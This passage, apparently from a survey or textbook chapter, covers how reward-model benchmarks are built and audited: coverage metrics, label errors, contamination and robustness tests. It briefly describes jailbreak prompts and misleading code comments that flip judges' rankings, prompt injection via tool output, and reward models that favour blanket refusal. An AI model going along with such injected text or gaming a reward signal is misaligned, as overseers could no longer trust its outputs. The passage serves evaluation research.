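*Usage logs* contain what people really ask, including requests that no designer would have thought of. *RMB* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) is a reward-model benchmark built mainly from WildChat, a large collection of real conversations with chatbots. Zhou, Zheng and colleagues decided what to look for by drawing up 49 scenarios from two existing classifications. The first lists types of tasks, such as translation, coding and summarising. They used 12 of these and divided them by hand into 37 scenarios, splitting translation, for example, into general, technical and literary translation. The other 12 scenarios are categories of harm from a safety classifier called Llama Guard, such as privacy, hate and self-harm, including one for prompts that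 fit several categories.

The divisions are this fine because a good answer looks different in each. A summary should be concise, but a story need not be. A request for help with a violent crime calls for a firm refusal, while someone who writes about self-harm also needs care. Two language models and a person sorted the ordinary requests into scenarios, and two versions of Llama Guard and a person sorted the harmful ones. The result was 2,134 ordinary prompts and 1,021 harmful ones.

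Dividing the tests by scenario revealed differences in performance, especially on harmful requests. In scenarios about sex, some reward models were right more than 70% of the time and others did worse than chance. All of them were weak on privacy and intellectual property. Among the top ten reward models, the rankings for helpfulness and harmlessness had a correlation of −0.57.

RMB also leaves out some situations because of how Zhou and colleagues filtered its prompts. They kept only conversations with fewer than five turns and fewer than 3,000 tokens, and only English ones except for translation tasks. Anything outside those limits has zero test weight, so the bound gives no guarantee for it. They also dropped ordinary prompts that a weak model already answered well. This makes it easier to tell strong reward models apart, but a policy in training can find bad answers to easy questions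 too. Some of the remaining scenarios have few prompts, with only 36 for classification compared with 357 for open questions.

*Written policies*, such as a company's usage rules, cover important situations however rarely they happen, but only those their writers foresaw. A developer who relies on logs alone may never test a rule that users have not yet tried to break.

*Expert and random behaviour* are common sources of test situations in control problems. Experts reach the states a good policy will visit but make few mistakes there, while random actions produce many mistakes but seldom get far into a task. Testers can combine the two by letting an expert act for a while and then switching to random actions, which gives mistakes at every stage. With language models, mixing answers from strong and weak models has a similar effect. Zhou and colleagues used 14 models from the top to the bottom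 of public leaderboards.

*The current policy's outputs* keep C low at the start of training, but they can soon be out of date. *SeekJudge* (Wan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trained agents to operate a computer and compared the verdicts of several judges with those of rule-based checks during training. One judge, CUAJudge, at first passed 7 percentage points fewer attempts than the rules did, but after 75 training steps it passed 18 points more. Testers who had sampled only from the untrained agent would have concluded that the judge was too strict. The rules make mistakes too, but their errors alone would not easily explain a swing of 25 points. A test set for reinforcement learning therefore needs new cases from several points in training.

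*Deliberate search* means looking for bad situations that the reward model scores highly. People can do this by hand, or a second policy can do it by training against the reward model. This search finds severe errors that sampling would take a very long time to reach. But the cases it finds don't show how often the errors occur, and errors on outputs a policy will almost never produce may do little harm. Testers should keep these cases separate from the other test cases and use them to find classes that deserve more test weight.

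### Measuring coverage of rules and topics

Developers can check a finished test set against a list of rules or against other data. *Inverting the Shield* (Lu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) defines a measure for each check. Both measures were developed for prompts that test whether language models refuse harmful requests, but the same calculations work for reward-model tests.

*Policy clause coverage* is the share of a written policy's rules that at least one request in the test set would break. Lu and colleagues calculated it for ten existing sets of harmful prompts, using policies that included the published rules of nine AI companies. HarmBench, a widely used set, covered every rule in Meta's policy but only about 77% of those in OpenAI's and Anthropic's. MaliciousInstruct, a smaller set, covered 46% of OpenAI's rules.

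The measure is easy to understand, and it produces a list of missing rules that someone can act on. But requiring only one request per rule is a weak standard. For a reward model, a situation includes the response as well as the prompt, so a rule should count as covered only if the test has responses that break it and responses that follow it. The test also needs harmless requests that resemble forbidden ones. Without them, a reward model that favours refusing everything would appear perfect.

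*Embedding coverage* needs no list of rules. An embedding model turns each text into a vector, so that texts with similar meanings have a small distance between them. A prompt in a reference collection counts as covered if the nearest test prompt is within a chosen distance τ. The score is

coverage = sum of the weights w_i of all covered reference prompts,

where w_i is proportional to the distance from prompt i to its k-th nearest neighbour in its own collection, and all the weights add up to 1. Lu and colleagues used k = 15. The weights stop a crowd of near-duplicates from dominating the score. Imagine a reference collection with 90 nearly identical prompts, each 0.05 from its 15th neighbour, and 10 isolated ones, each at 0.6. A test set that covers only the crowd reaches 90% of the prompts but scores 4.5 / (4.5 + 6) = 43%.

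For most collections, the score hardly depends on k, but it depends heavily on the distance threshold τ. Lu and colleagues measured how well their own prompts covered SOS-Bench, a set of harmful questions about science, and found coverage of 9% at a threshold of 0.4, 54% at 0.5 and 95% at 0.6. A coverage figure is therefore close to meaningless without its threshold, and test makers should report coverage at several thresholds.

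An embedding mainly captures what a text is about, so an answer with the correct dose and one with ten times that dose probably have very similar embeddings, even though the reward model has to tell them apart. Embedding coverage can show that a topic is missing from the test, but a high coverage score doesn't show that the test includes the right kinds of mistakes.

### Situations in agent tasks

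For an agent that works through a computer's screen, a reward model may score a whole attempt or each step. What counts as a situation depends on the input the model receives. *RLAnything* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) gives its step-scoring model a summary of the earlier actions, the two latest screenshots and the action between them. If the agent deleted a file ten steps ago and the summary omits it, the reward model can't take the deletion into account. Test cases must present the same information in the same form, including the summaries, because a test that shows the full history would measure performance on inputs the model will never receive.

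Application, operating system, stage of the task and type of mistake matter more here than topic or language. The agent that produced the step also matters more, since different agents fail in different ways.

*CUARewardBench* (2025), from the Youtu-Agent Team at Tencent, was the first benchmark for computer use to test both reward models that judge whole attempts and those that judge single steps. It has 272 attempts at tasks in 10 categories of desktop software, and labels for 346 steps. Seven agents, with success rates from 26% to 51%, produced the attempts. The team defines a step as correct if it makes success more likely. They chose good steps that help a lot without being obvious and bad steps that do damage but look reasonable, because these are hard to judge. They also looked for bad steps in successful attempts and good steps in failed ones, so that a reward model can't judge a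 step simply by the attempt's result.

The benchmark excludes impossible tasks, attempts of 25 steps or more, and tasks that no agent or nearly every agent solved. It also largely leaves out redundant steps, which are hard to label reliably. These choices reduce labelling work and make the labels more dependable, but they leave out situations that a policy could reach. Wang and colleagues let their agent take up to 30 steps per attempt in training, so the test would not cover the last few steps of a 30-step attempt. It also would not cover an agent that claims to have completed an impossible task.

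CUAStepBench, a newer benchmark by Wan and colleagues, closes some of these gaps. It is built from 278 attempts in 177 applications on Android, Windows, Ubuntu, macOS and the web. People labelled all 5,634 steps. Only about 500 are errors, so a reward model that approved everything would be right 91% of the time. The best judge in their comparison found 43% of the errors. *Adaptive-Group Process Rewards for GUI Agents* (October 2026) tests its reward model on both benchmarks.

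CUARewardBench and CUAStepBench define errors differently. If an agent changes the wrong setting and later changes it back, the first change is a bad step in CUARewardBench, because the agent needs extra actions to undo it. In CUAStepBench it counts as correct, because the mistake doesn't affect the final result. Developers who combine the two sets should keep such steps as a separate class.

The way Wan and colleagues picked difficult attempts leaves a more worrying gap. They ran their own judging system on the candidates and kept those it was unsure about, then balanced the selection by length, application and type of task. This removes attempts that the system judged confidently and correctly, as intended, but also those it judged confidently and wrongly. Training pushes a policy toward exactly those errors in which a bad attempt earns a high score. Adding a random sample of the confidently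 judged attempts would be an easy way to check how common such errors are.

### Recording what remains uncovered

Every test set has gaps, so its documentation should list them. Kuhn and colleagues show how to measure which combinations of values an existing set contains. In their example, four tests vary four yes-or-no factors. The tests contain 19 of the 24 possible pairs of values (79%), but only two of the six pairs of factors (33%) appear in all four combinations. Both figures are correct, so the documentation should report both and list the five missing pairs of values. Large test sets often have high coverage without being designed for it. For example, a set of over 7,000 tests for spacecraft software completely covered 82% of its pairs of factors.

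Percentages alone don't show which gaps matter, so each known gap needs a reason and a condition for closing it. For the pharmacy assistant, part of the record might look like this:

| Situation with no test cases | Reason | When to add cases |
|---|---|---|
| Doses, in Arabic, after more than 20 messages | Pair coverage leaves it out | It exceeds 0.5% of the policy's answers |
| Languages other than the four tested | No qualified labellers | The first such requests appear in the logs |
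| Tool output that contains instructions from a stranger | The assistant can't yet search the web | Before web search goes live |

The same record can also hold the test weight of each class that has cases. During training, the team samples the policy's outputs, sorts them into the classes and divides each class's share of the outputs by its test weight. This gives a running estimate of C. If a class with 2% of the test weight grows to 30% of the outputs, its ratio is 15, and it needs more cases before anyone relies on the old result.

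Some outputs won't fit any class, and their share shows how much the list of factors has missed. A method by the statistician I. J. Good and Alan Turing estimates the share of further outputs that will have a combination of levels not found in the sample. It divides the number of combinations that occur exactly once in the sample by the number of outputs sampled. If 30 combinations occur once among 1,000 outputs, the estimate is 3%. It holds only for the policy that produced those outputs, so the team has to repeat it as training changes the policy.

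## Collecting and labelling the test cases

Once testers have chosen their classes, they need prompts for each class, responses to those prompts, and labels that mark the better response. RewardBench 2 is a useful example of all these steps because Malik and colleagues documented their choices, tested several of them, and then trained policies to see what the scores predicted. They were also fixing known faults in the first version. *RewardBench* (2024) acknowledged that most of its labels came from semi-automatic methods, that some models might have trained on its data, and that nobody knew whether its scores were related to the results of training.

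### Prompts and responses

About 70% of the prompts are requests that people had typed into a chatbot, taken from previously unpublished conversations from the same source as WildChat. Malik and colleagues sorted them by quality and topic with classifiers, read the candidates, and cut roughly 3,000 prompts to 1,865. The safety prompts come from CoCoNot, an existing collection of requests that a model should not simply fulfil. The team wrote the prompts for Ties with some help from AI.

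Most earlier benchmarks took their prompts from the tests that developers use to grade finished policies. A reward model that has trained on the problems in one of those tests will do well on a benchmark made from the same problems, and it will also pick good answers when used for best-of-n sampling on the test itself. The benchmark then seems to predict the policy's results, but both scores reflect the same memorised problems. To rule this out, the team compared its prompts with 20 widely used evaluations and made sure that none overlapped.

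The responses come from 20 language models and a few human writers. In the factuality domain, the wrong responses include both natural errors, which models made on their own, and induced errors, which the team got by instructing models to insert subtle mistakes. Induced errors are convenient because they come with a provisional label, but natural errors made the harder test when the team compared the two. A benchmark with only induced errors would therefore probably overstate a reward model's accuracy. The team used both kinds because natural errors alone gave too few cases.

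Induced errors allow tighter control over how the right and wrong answers differ. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) praises the benchmark RM-Bench for planting errors in answers from a single strong model, so that the wrong answer may differ from the right one by a single word and its style doesn't reveal that it is wrong. But the planting sometimes fails. In *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, Land and Bikel (2026) found pairs in RM-Bench in which the two answers had the same content.

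If all the good answers in a test came from Llama, reward models built on Llama would have an advantage. Using several source models also protects against this bias. Malik and colleagues had reward models rank responses from eight language models to 977 prompts, and found that reward models ranked their own base model's responses somewhat higher than other reward models did.

Taking responses from different sources can also reveal which answer is correct. In the first RewardBench, the correct mathematics answers were in a LaTeX box and the incorrect ones came after a "# Answer" heading, so a reward model could pass by looking for the box. For precise instruction following, Malik and colleagues therefore took all four responses to a prompt from the same model. Otherwise a strong model that ignored the instruction might have written a better answer than a weak model that obeyed it, and it would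 be unclear which to label correct. For factuality, they tried taking responses from one model and from several, and found no clear difference in difficulty.

The team needed a special pool of models for the safety cases because recent models nearly always refuse when they should. It added weak models, including one deliberately given little safety training, and used system prompts to keep models from refusing. There was hardly another way to get enough bad answers, but these answers may not resemble the ones that a strong policy would learn to write.

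### Six ways to find the right answer

No single method of labelling works for all six domains.

| Domain | How the team established the right answer |
|---|---|
| Factuality | GPT-4o sorted responses into accurate and inaccurate, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet then had to pick the same response as the most accurate of the four |
| Precise instruction following | A program checked whether each response met the instruction |
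| Mathematics | The most common answer among many attempts became the reference, a small language model matched responses to it, and people checked every case |
| Safety | GPT-4o applied a written rubric for each type of request, and people checked about half the cases |
| Focus | The wrong responses answer a slightly altered prompt, and people checked the method but not every case |
| Ties | The team wrote the cases with help from AI and checked them by hand |

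The second check on factuality removed about 30% of the cases. Rounding, units and long answers in the mathematics cases caused so many automatic matching errors that the team had to read everything. Focus cases take the least work to label, since the label follows from how the team produced the response.

For the safety domain, the team left out types of request on which reasonable developers disagree. In each remaining case, one response rightly declines at least part of the request and the other three comply, so this domain can't detect a reward model that favours refusing everything.

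Outside the Ties subset, random guessing picks the one correct response among four 25% of the time, compared with 50% for pairs, which leaves more room between chance and a good model's score.

Ties tests whether a reward model scores some answers higher than others that are equally good. On the rainbow question, suppose a reward model gives "red" 3.0, "green" 2.6, "blue" 2.2 and "brown" 1.9. Every correct answer beats the incorrect one, so the model passes the first half of the test. It fails the second half because the gap between the worst correct answer and the incorrect one (0.3) is smaller than the gap between "red" and "blue" (0.8). A policy trained on these scores would gain more reward by switching from "blue" to "red" than by switching from "brown" to "blue", and it would probably end up answering "red" every time.

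### What the scores predicted

In the best-of-n experiment that produced the correlation of 0.87, the model Tulu 3 8B SFT generated 16 responses to each prompt from the seven tests, and each of the 113 reward models selected the responses it scored highest. Scores in the Factuality domain correlated most closely with the results, and scores in the mathematics domain were especially useful for predicting results in mathematics and coding. Focus and Ties scores were less predictive, possibly because none of the seven tests requires those skills.

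The team deliberately chose a weak model to write the responses. Stronger models were right so often that choosing among their 16 answers made little difference, and the seven tests no longer gave consistent results about which reward models were good. So the 0.87 applies to a policy that still makes many mistakes, and it may be lower for a better one.

The second experiment used proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. The team trained Tulu 3 8B SFT with each of 17 reward models and averaged each resulting policy's scores over nine tests. Before PPO training, the model scored 54.1.

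| Reward models | Number | RewardBench 2 | Best-of-16 | Policy after PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Built on Tulu, trained on similar prompts | 9 | 49.8–68.7 | 48.0–53.8 | 59.5–60.7 |
| The same, but with poor scores | 3 | 6.1–42.0 | 20.8–49.8 | 38.0–56.4 |
| Built on Tulu, trained on other prompts | 2 | 65.6–66.7 | 49.2–50.0 | 57.0–58.5 |
| Built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 3 | 69.4–72.9 | 54.7–56.4 | 54.5–56.4 |

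Bad reward models did produce bad policies. But above a score of about 50, the benchmark did not help in choosing among the nine reward models in the first row. The best policy came from one that scored 55.6, and the correlation within the group is about −0.26, which is indistinguishable from zero with only nine models.

The reward models in the last row had the highest benchmark scores and the best results in best-of-16 sampling, yet PPO with them barely improved the policy. They chose well among the original policy's responses, so the problem presumably arose with the responses that the policy moved towards in training. Malik and colleagues describe this as a difference in lineage, but Tulu 3 and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct were both trained from Llama 3.1 8B and differ only in their later training. The team left out reward models that split text into tokens differently from Tulu, so the experiment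 doesn't show how models less closely related to the policy would do.

The plateau may also look flatter than it was in training, because the team reported each policy's best checkpoint (saved version) over a range of settings. A policy that peaked early and then got much worse would look the same as one that improved steadily, so these figures mostly hide overoptimisation, the failure one would most want a benchmark to predict. The team advises copying the recipe of a high-scoring reward model and training it on the policy's own lineage, instead of downloading the finished model.

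### Verifiers, voters, experts and judges

Programs that check answers (verifiers) are cheap to run and return the same result for the same answer every time, but they check only the requirements someone has written into them. Land and Bikel found a JavaScript problem in RM-Bench that requires two counts. The code labelled correct ends with "return (evenCount, oddCount)", which in JavaScript returns only the second count, while the code labelled incorrect returns both. The tests used to assign the labels did not catch the bug.

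Votes from users, like those in Preference Proxy Evaluations, show what people like, including answers that are long or agreeable and wrong.

Expert labelling is the usual remedy when voters can't judge, but it takes a lot of time. For *LegalRewardBench* (2026), five master's students in law spent 560 hours checking preferences between answers to Chinese legal tasks, even though rules had already settled the easily checked tasks and a language model had scored the rest. *OSReward* (2026), a benchmark for agents that operate computers, took about 800 hours. Three graduate students independently labelled each attempt and wrote down their reasons, and experienced researchers settled the disagreements. The written reasons gave the researchers arguments to weigh and probably discouraged careless labelling.

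Raw agreement between two labellers can be misleading. In *IF-RewardBench* (2026), two people judged whether responses followed instructions, and at first they agreed 92% of the time. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance, was only 0.67. It is

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e),

where p_o is the observed agreement and p_e the agreement expected if both people answered at random with their usual frequencies. Solving for p_e gives 0.76. With two possible verdicts, that is what one would expect if both people marked about 86% of the cases as "followed". Most of the 92% was therefore easy to get. By comparison, the two AI researchers who labelled research ideas for *IdeaReward* (2026) reached a kappa of 0.84 before they discussed their differences, on ideas that the team had restricted to their own fields.

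Asking people to confirm a label is quicker than asking them to produce one. For each robot video in *RoboReward* (2026), one person saw a proposed score and a language model's reasons for it, then accepted or rejected the score. The team discarded the rejected cases and kept 2,831. But someone who has just read a plausible justification is likely to miss more errors than someone who starts from the video alone. Discarding the rejected cases also removes situations that the automatic labeller got wrong, which may well be difficult for a reward model too.

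Testers can label cases without people by keeping only those on which language models agree. Suppose two models each judge 85% of yes-or-no cases correctly and their errors are independent. Both are right on 72.25% of cases and both are wrong on 2.25%, so about 3% of the labels they agree on are wrong. If they learned the same misconceptions and are both wrong on 5% of cases, they are both right on 75%. The share of wrong labels then rises to 5/80, or about 6%, and adding more models with the same misconceptions would not correct those labels.

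Judges can also bias a test towards models that resemble them. In the first RewardBench, GPT-4 decided some of the labels for difficult chat prompts, and *HelpSteer3-Preference* points out that this favours reward models trained on GPT-4's preferences.

### What wrong labels do to a score

Suppose a reward model is right on a share a of pairs, and a share e of the labels is wrong. If the two kinds of error are independent, the measured accuracy is

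a(1 − e) + (1 − a)e.

If 10% of the labels are wrong, a model that is right 95% of the time scores 0.95 × 0.90 + 0.05 × 0.10 = 86%, and a perfect model scores 90%. The second term counts the pairs on which the model and the label are both wrong, and therefore agree. Wrong labels also multiply the differences between models by 1 − 2e, where e is the share of wrong labels. A model that is right 90% of the time scores 82%, so a lead of 5 points becomes a lead of 4. If each test case has one correct response among four instead of a pair, the first model's score is nearly the same, at 85.7%.

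Ten percent turns out to be a realistic figure. Land, who also worked on RewardBench 2, and Bikel collected answers from 114 models to 20,986 cases in seven benchmarks. Normally, stronger models match a label more often than weaker ones. If stronger models match it less often, the label is suspect. To measure this, they used a formula from educational testing for the probability that a model of ability θ matches the label of a given case:

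P = c + (d − c) × σ(a(θ − b)).

Here σ is the logistic function, which rises from 0 to 1, and b is the difficulty of the case. The parameter a (not the accuracy above) is how sharply the case separates weak from strong models, c is the probability for very weak models, and d is the probability for very strong ones. They fitted the formula to each case twice, once with d fixed at 1 and once at 0. They flagged the case if the second version, in which P falls as ability rises, fitted the answers better.

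They flagged 874 cases, about 5% of those they could fit. GPT-5.4, which weighed the arguments on both sides of each case, considered 81% of the flagged cases mislabelled or a matter of taste, compared with 3% of the others. In RewardBench 2 the method flagged 7% of the safety cases, 9% in mathematics, 10% in factuality, 10% in Focus and 21% in precise instruction following. That is 139 of 1,373 cases, or one in ten. (The audit did not include Ties.)

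The domain in which a program assigned the labels has the highest share. The program probably worked as intended, but often one response meets the instruction to the letter while another does more of what the user wanted. Human checks didn't remove all errors either. People had read everything in the mathematics domain, yet one solution labelled correct there confuses the constants c and C, and every language model in the panel preferred a different answer. In a safety case, the label favours a refusal to write a script for *Game of Thrones*.

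Other errors came from older datasets that the benchmarks drew on. A word problem in GSM8K, a popular set of school maths problems, has two people each eating four apples a day for 30 days and gives the answer as 150. The correct answer is 240, which isn't among the options in the multiple-choice version. In another case, a team rewrote a physics problem with ten options and lost the correct answer, and a reward-model benchmark then copied the wrong answer key.

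Label quality differs between classes, and this accounts for part of the difference in their scores. If 21% of the labels in a class were wrong, a perfect reward model would score 79% there. Precise instruction following is also the domain where the leading models score lowest, and bad labels explain some of that, though far from all. Someone who picks reward models by their weakest class should check the labels in that class first.

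A flag is a reason to recheck a case, but not enough reason to change its label. The method flagged 6 of 165 cases in GPQA, a set of science questions that experts had vetted carefully. On those six, weak models guessed and stronger ones all chose the same plausible wrong answer. Testers who deleted every flagged case would lose the cases where strong models make the same mistake, which are among the most useful in a reward-model test. A person has to decide whether each label is wrong, preferably without knowing which answer the models chose.

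An earlier check found the labels much more accurate. *A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling* (2025) took 50 of the cases in the first RewardBench that its ten best reward models most often got wrong, and had three doctoral students judge each one. The majority agreed with the label 98% of the time. Land and Bikel flagged only about 4% of that benchmark, but cases that good models fail should include many more bad labels than average. One possible explanation for the high agreement is that the ten reward models were weak enough to fail mostly on difficult cases with correct labels. The sample was also small.

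Wrong labels do less damage in training than in a test, because a model can average over many examples. *Aligning to Illusions* (2026) trained reward models on human preferences after swapping a share of the labels at random. With 10% swapped, pairwise accuracy fell by only 0.9 points, so a test would hardly reveal the problem with the training data. As the researchers swapped more labels, the scores depended more on response length. Swapping half the labels left them with no information, yet a model trained on them still tended to score longer responses higher.

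### Keeping test cases out of training data

The formula for measured accuracy assumes that a reward model agrees with wrong labels only by accident. A model that has learned the labels themselves will agree with wrong ones more often, which can reveal that it has learned them. Land and Bikel found that Skywork-Reward-V2 Llama 8B, a scalar model near the top of the RewardBench 2 leaderboard, agreed with the labels they had detected as wrong 78% of the time, while comparable reward models did so 38% of the time. Suppose one model agrees with 78% of wrong labels and another with 38%, and both are right on 95% of the correctly labelled pairs in a test with 10% wrong labels. The first would have a measured accuracy of 93.3% and the second 89.3%, so the first would lead by four points without being any better.

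One possible cause is contamination, the use of test data in training, which is common and usually accidental. Nathan Lambert's book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) lists several public training sets in which searches for shared runs of eight words or tokens (8-grams) found prompts from well-known tests. WildChat, for instance, overlaps with some safety evaluations.

Skywork, which made that reward model, had already faced this problem once. In 2024 the RewardBench team told it that about 5,000 prompts in its training data might overlap with the benchmark. *Skywork-Reward* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) reports that the prompts came from a synthetic dataset generated by Llama 3.1 405B, and that the RewardBench team suspected Llama had trained on them and was repeating them. A script that searched for shared runs of 7 to 13 words found 5,402 affected prompts in Skywork's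 data and 15,349 in another dataset that many developers used.

When Liu and colleagues removed the training pairs whose prompts matched the benchmark's and retrained, scores rose from 93.8 to 94.3 for the larger model and from 92.5 to 93.1 for the smaller one. A training pair can share a prompt with the benchmark but have different responses or labels, and they suspect that many of the removed pairs expressed preferences that the benchmark doesn't share. Overlap in prompts is therefore a warning, but it doesn't show that a score is too high.

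*Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) reports that the newer model's developers removed every training example that shared a 13-gram with a benchmark prompt, and later searched whole prompts and responses for shorter matches. This makes verbatim copies an unlikely explanation for the 78%, but the search would have missed paraphrased copies. It also would not have shown whether the developers kept whichever version of the model scored best on the benchmark, since doing so requires no test data in training. Land and Bikel had no access to the training data, and note that a model may share a benchmark's labelling habits for innocent reasons.

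Matching on short runs of shared words flags stock phrases, but requiring longer runs misses lightly reworded text. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) requires a second sign of overlap besides a shared run of words, such as the same quoted title or named report. Its rule removed only 27 of 12,999 writing prompts.

Keeping the test cases private is the surest way to prevent developers from fitting reward models to them, but it also prevents outsiders from finding wrong labels. Land and Bikel could find the bad labels only because the cases were public, and a private benchmark with one wrong label in ten could go uncorrected for years. A reasonable compromise is to build two sets with the same procedure, publish one and keep the other private. If a reward model does much better on the public set than on the private one, and other models don't, its developers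 have probably fitted it to the public cases. If there is no private set, new versions of the old questions, for example with different numbers, serve the same purpose.

### When people disagree

Some labels are neither right nor wrong. In one of the flagged cases in the first RewardBench, the prompt is a request for a slogan for an environmental charity, and the two responses are a plain slogan and a poetic one. If 70% of people prefer the plain slogan, a reward model that always picks the response most people prefer will match a randomly chosen person's label 70% of the time. More careful labelling wouldn't reduce the remaining 30% disagreement, even though it looks like a label error rate, because it comes from differences in taste rather than mistakes.

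Testers can drop such cases, as Malik and colleagues did with contested safety requests, or record how the votes split and treat near-even cases as ties. They can also specify whose preference counts, as *Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) does. Its 2,830 cases come from LaMP-QA, a collection of questions on art, lifestyle and society that includes each asker's earlier posts and a list of about five points the asker wants an answer to address. Google's Gemini 3 Flash wrote two answers to each question, one that addressed those points and one that avoided them.

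Five people then rated all 5,660 answers from 1 to 5, and a sixth sent unsatisfactory ones back for rewriting. The preferred answers averaged 4.8 to 4.9 on the asker's own points, and the others averaged 1.4 to 1.5. For general helpfulness, the averages were about 4.9 for the preferred answers and 4.4 for the others. The pairs therefore differ mainly in personal fit, as Ma and colleagues intended, but the preferred answers are also slightly more helpful in general.

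The best reward model, again Gemini 3 Flash, chose the preferred answer in 72% to 76% of cases, depending on the subject. When it also had the asker's list, it reached 98% to 99%, which shows that the labels are consistent with the lists. Ma and colleagues conclude that reward models are bad at inferring what a particular person wants. But in the main test, the reward models had neither the list nor the earlier posts to infer this from. If two people ask the same question and want opposite answers, a reward model with no information about them has to be wrong about one of them. The best possible score without that information is unknown, but surely below 98%.

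The more telling experiment gave the reward models the earlier posts. Accuracy fell, probably because the models had never trained on such input. When a separate model first turned the posts into a list of likely wishes, accuracy recovered and often rose above its original level. So a personal label in a test set is fair only if the input contains what a reward model would need to predict it, in a form the model can use.

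It is less clear why reward models given no information about the asker do so much better than chance. Ma and colleagues point out that many personal wishes are also ordinary good advice. The answers' differences in general quality and style may also help. A simple classifier given only how often each answer used 150 common words, such as "the" and "of", picked the preferred answer 61% to 65% of the time, more often than the weakest reward model. But rewording all the answers changed the accuracy of six reward models by at most 2.1 points, so these models can't have relied much on exact wording.

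Ma and colleagues also report that their benchmark predicts the quality of trained policies better than two earlier personalised benchmarks do. That may be true, but they compared only six reward models. The rank correlation was 0.26 with best-of-16 results and 0.37 with PPO results, and with six models it would have to reach about 0.89 to be statistically significant. The reward model that came first on the benchmark produced the best policy, but the one that came last produced the second best. Their narrow confidence intervals are for each reward model's accuracy, which is measured on hundreds of pairs, and don't account for the small number of models.

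## Testing which features the reward model responds to

A reward model can pick the better answer for the wrong reason. If the better answers in its training data are usually longer, a model that only measures length will agree with the labels on most pairs, and so will a model that checks facts. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) explains that a limited set of preferences can't distinguish the true reward from incorrect functions that fit the same data. The difference between the two models only shows once the policy starts writing long, wrong answers.

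Test sets contain shortcuts of this kind too. *UNMASK* (2026) used a program to search RewardBench 2 for surface features that separate correct responses from incorrect ones. In the Focus domain, length and formatting were the main signs of a wrong answer, so a reward model could do well there just by marking down long, formatted answers. In the safety domain, one type of apologetic refusal appeared only in correct responses. The search found no such features in the precise instruction following domain, but it may have missed features that its rules can't express.

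### Pairs that differ in one feature

To find out which features a reward model responds to, testers can build sets of cases that differ in only one feature. Suppose a customer asks a pharmacy assistant for the maximum daily dose of paracetamol for a healthy adult, and the correct answer is 4 grams. Testers can add bullet points, write "4,000 milligrams" instead, or open with a friendlier sentence. None of these changes affects the content, so each version should still score higher than an answer with the wrong dose. If testers change only "4 grams" to "14 grams", the new version should score lower than the original. For a robot that has to lift a cup, the reward should depend on whether the gripper holds the cup, not on the colour of the table.

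A test needs both changes that should affect the score and changes, such as formatting, that should not. A reward model that gives every answer the same score would pass a test that changed only formatting, even though its scores don't distinguish good answers from bad ones.

Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, create both kinds of pairs for training, and testers can use the same method. A language model lists the qualities that matter for a question, such as accuracy, and rewrites an answer to make it better or worse in one of them. For pairs that should tie, the team attaches two existing answers to an unrelated question. Neither answer is useful there, so a strong preference for one probably comes from length, tone or some other surface feature, which testers don't have to guess in advance.

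A language model that rewrites an answer also adds its own style. To test for length bias, *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition* (2026) therefore rewrites an answer once, shortens the rewrite, and compares the two rewritten versions. Comparing the short version with the original would mix the effect of length with the effect of the rewriter's style.

*DynaCF* (2026) gives a simple way to measure the result. Let m be the score of the better answer minus the score of the worse one, and m′ the same difference after a surface change to the better answer. Then

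margin change = |m − m′|, and the preference flips if m′ < 0.

If the correct answer scores 3.1 with bullet points and 1.8 without them, and the wrong answer scores 2.0, then m is 1.1 and m′ is −0.2. The margin falls by 1.3 and the preference flips. As defined, the flip count also includes pairs that the model already ranked wrongly, so testers should count only flips where m is positive.

### reWordBench

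*reWordBench* (Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues, 2025) applies 28 transformations to the first RewardBench. Nine are controlled changes made with templates, such as adding a random Twitter handle or encoding the prompt in a simple cipher. Ten are naturalistic and imitate noise in real inputs, such as typing errors, paraphrases and speech-recognition mistakes. The other nine each target one domain: four for Python code, one for mathematics, and four "jailbreak" prompts that try to persuade a model not to refuse harmful requests.

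The team mainly checked whether the ranking stayed correct, not whether the scores stayed the same. Ten quotation marks around an answer might reasonably lower its score, but if both answers have them, the better one should still score higher.

They tested ten of the best models on RewardBench at the end of 2024, seven scalar models and three judges. The table shows the accuracy of two of them before and after some of the changes.

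| Change | Kind | Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2 (scalar) | Skywork-Critic-Llama-3.1-70B (judge) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random Twitter handle added | Controlled | 92% → 90% | 93% → 93% |
| Prompt in a cipher (Rot-13) | Controlled | 91% → 66% | 95% → 86% |
| Typing errors | Naturalistic | 91% → 87% | 92% → 90% |
| Paraphrase | Naturalistic | 91% → 75% | 92% → 82% |
| Lookalike characters from other alphabets | Naturalistic | 90% → 59% | 92% → 59% |
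| Answer formats swapped | Mathematics | 95% → 73% | 97% → 83% |
| "# bad" after every line of both programs | Code | 93% → 93% | 99% → 99% |
| "# bad" in the correct program, "# good" in the wrong one | Code | 93% → 22% | 99% → 42% |
| Each program followed by the other | Code | 93% → 15% | 99% → 49% |

Comments do not affect what a program does, and neither does code placed after the final return statement. Yet with misleading comments, eight of the ten models scored below the 50% expected from guessing, and the lowest scored 10%. A model that simply could not tell the programs apart would score about 50%, so a score of 10% means that the comments largely decided the ranking. Putting "# bad" in both programs is a useful control, since it shows that clutter alone did not lower these two models' scores.

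Models differed widely in what they were sensitive to. One jailbreak prompt cut the accuracy of Self-taught-evaluator, a 70-billion-parameter judge, from 91% to 8%, but hardly affected the scalar model in the table. The scalar model with the highest original accuracy lost its lead under 18 of the 28 transformations.

Some of the losses may come from the transformations themselves. A language model wrote the paraphrases, and Wu and colleagues checked only a small number by hand, so a few may have changed the meaning and therefore the correct label.

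The drop in accuracy can also understate how many rankings a change affects. If a change makes 10% of pairs go from right to wrong and 8% from wrong to right, accuracy falls by only 2 points although 18% of the rankings have changed. Accuracy can even rise, as it did for QRM-Llama3.1-8B, from 70% to 91%, when both programs had "# bad" after every line. Those comments should not have affected its rankings, so testers should report the share of rankings that change in either direction.

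#### Training on paraphrases

To make a reward model more stable, the team added a penalty to its training. For a response y with a human score s and a paraphrase y′, the training minimises

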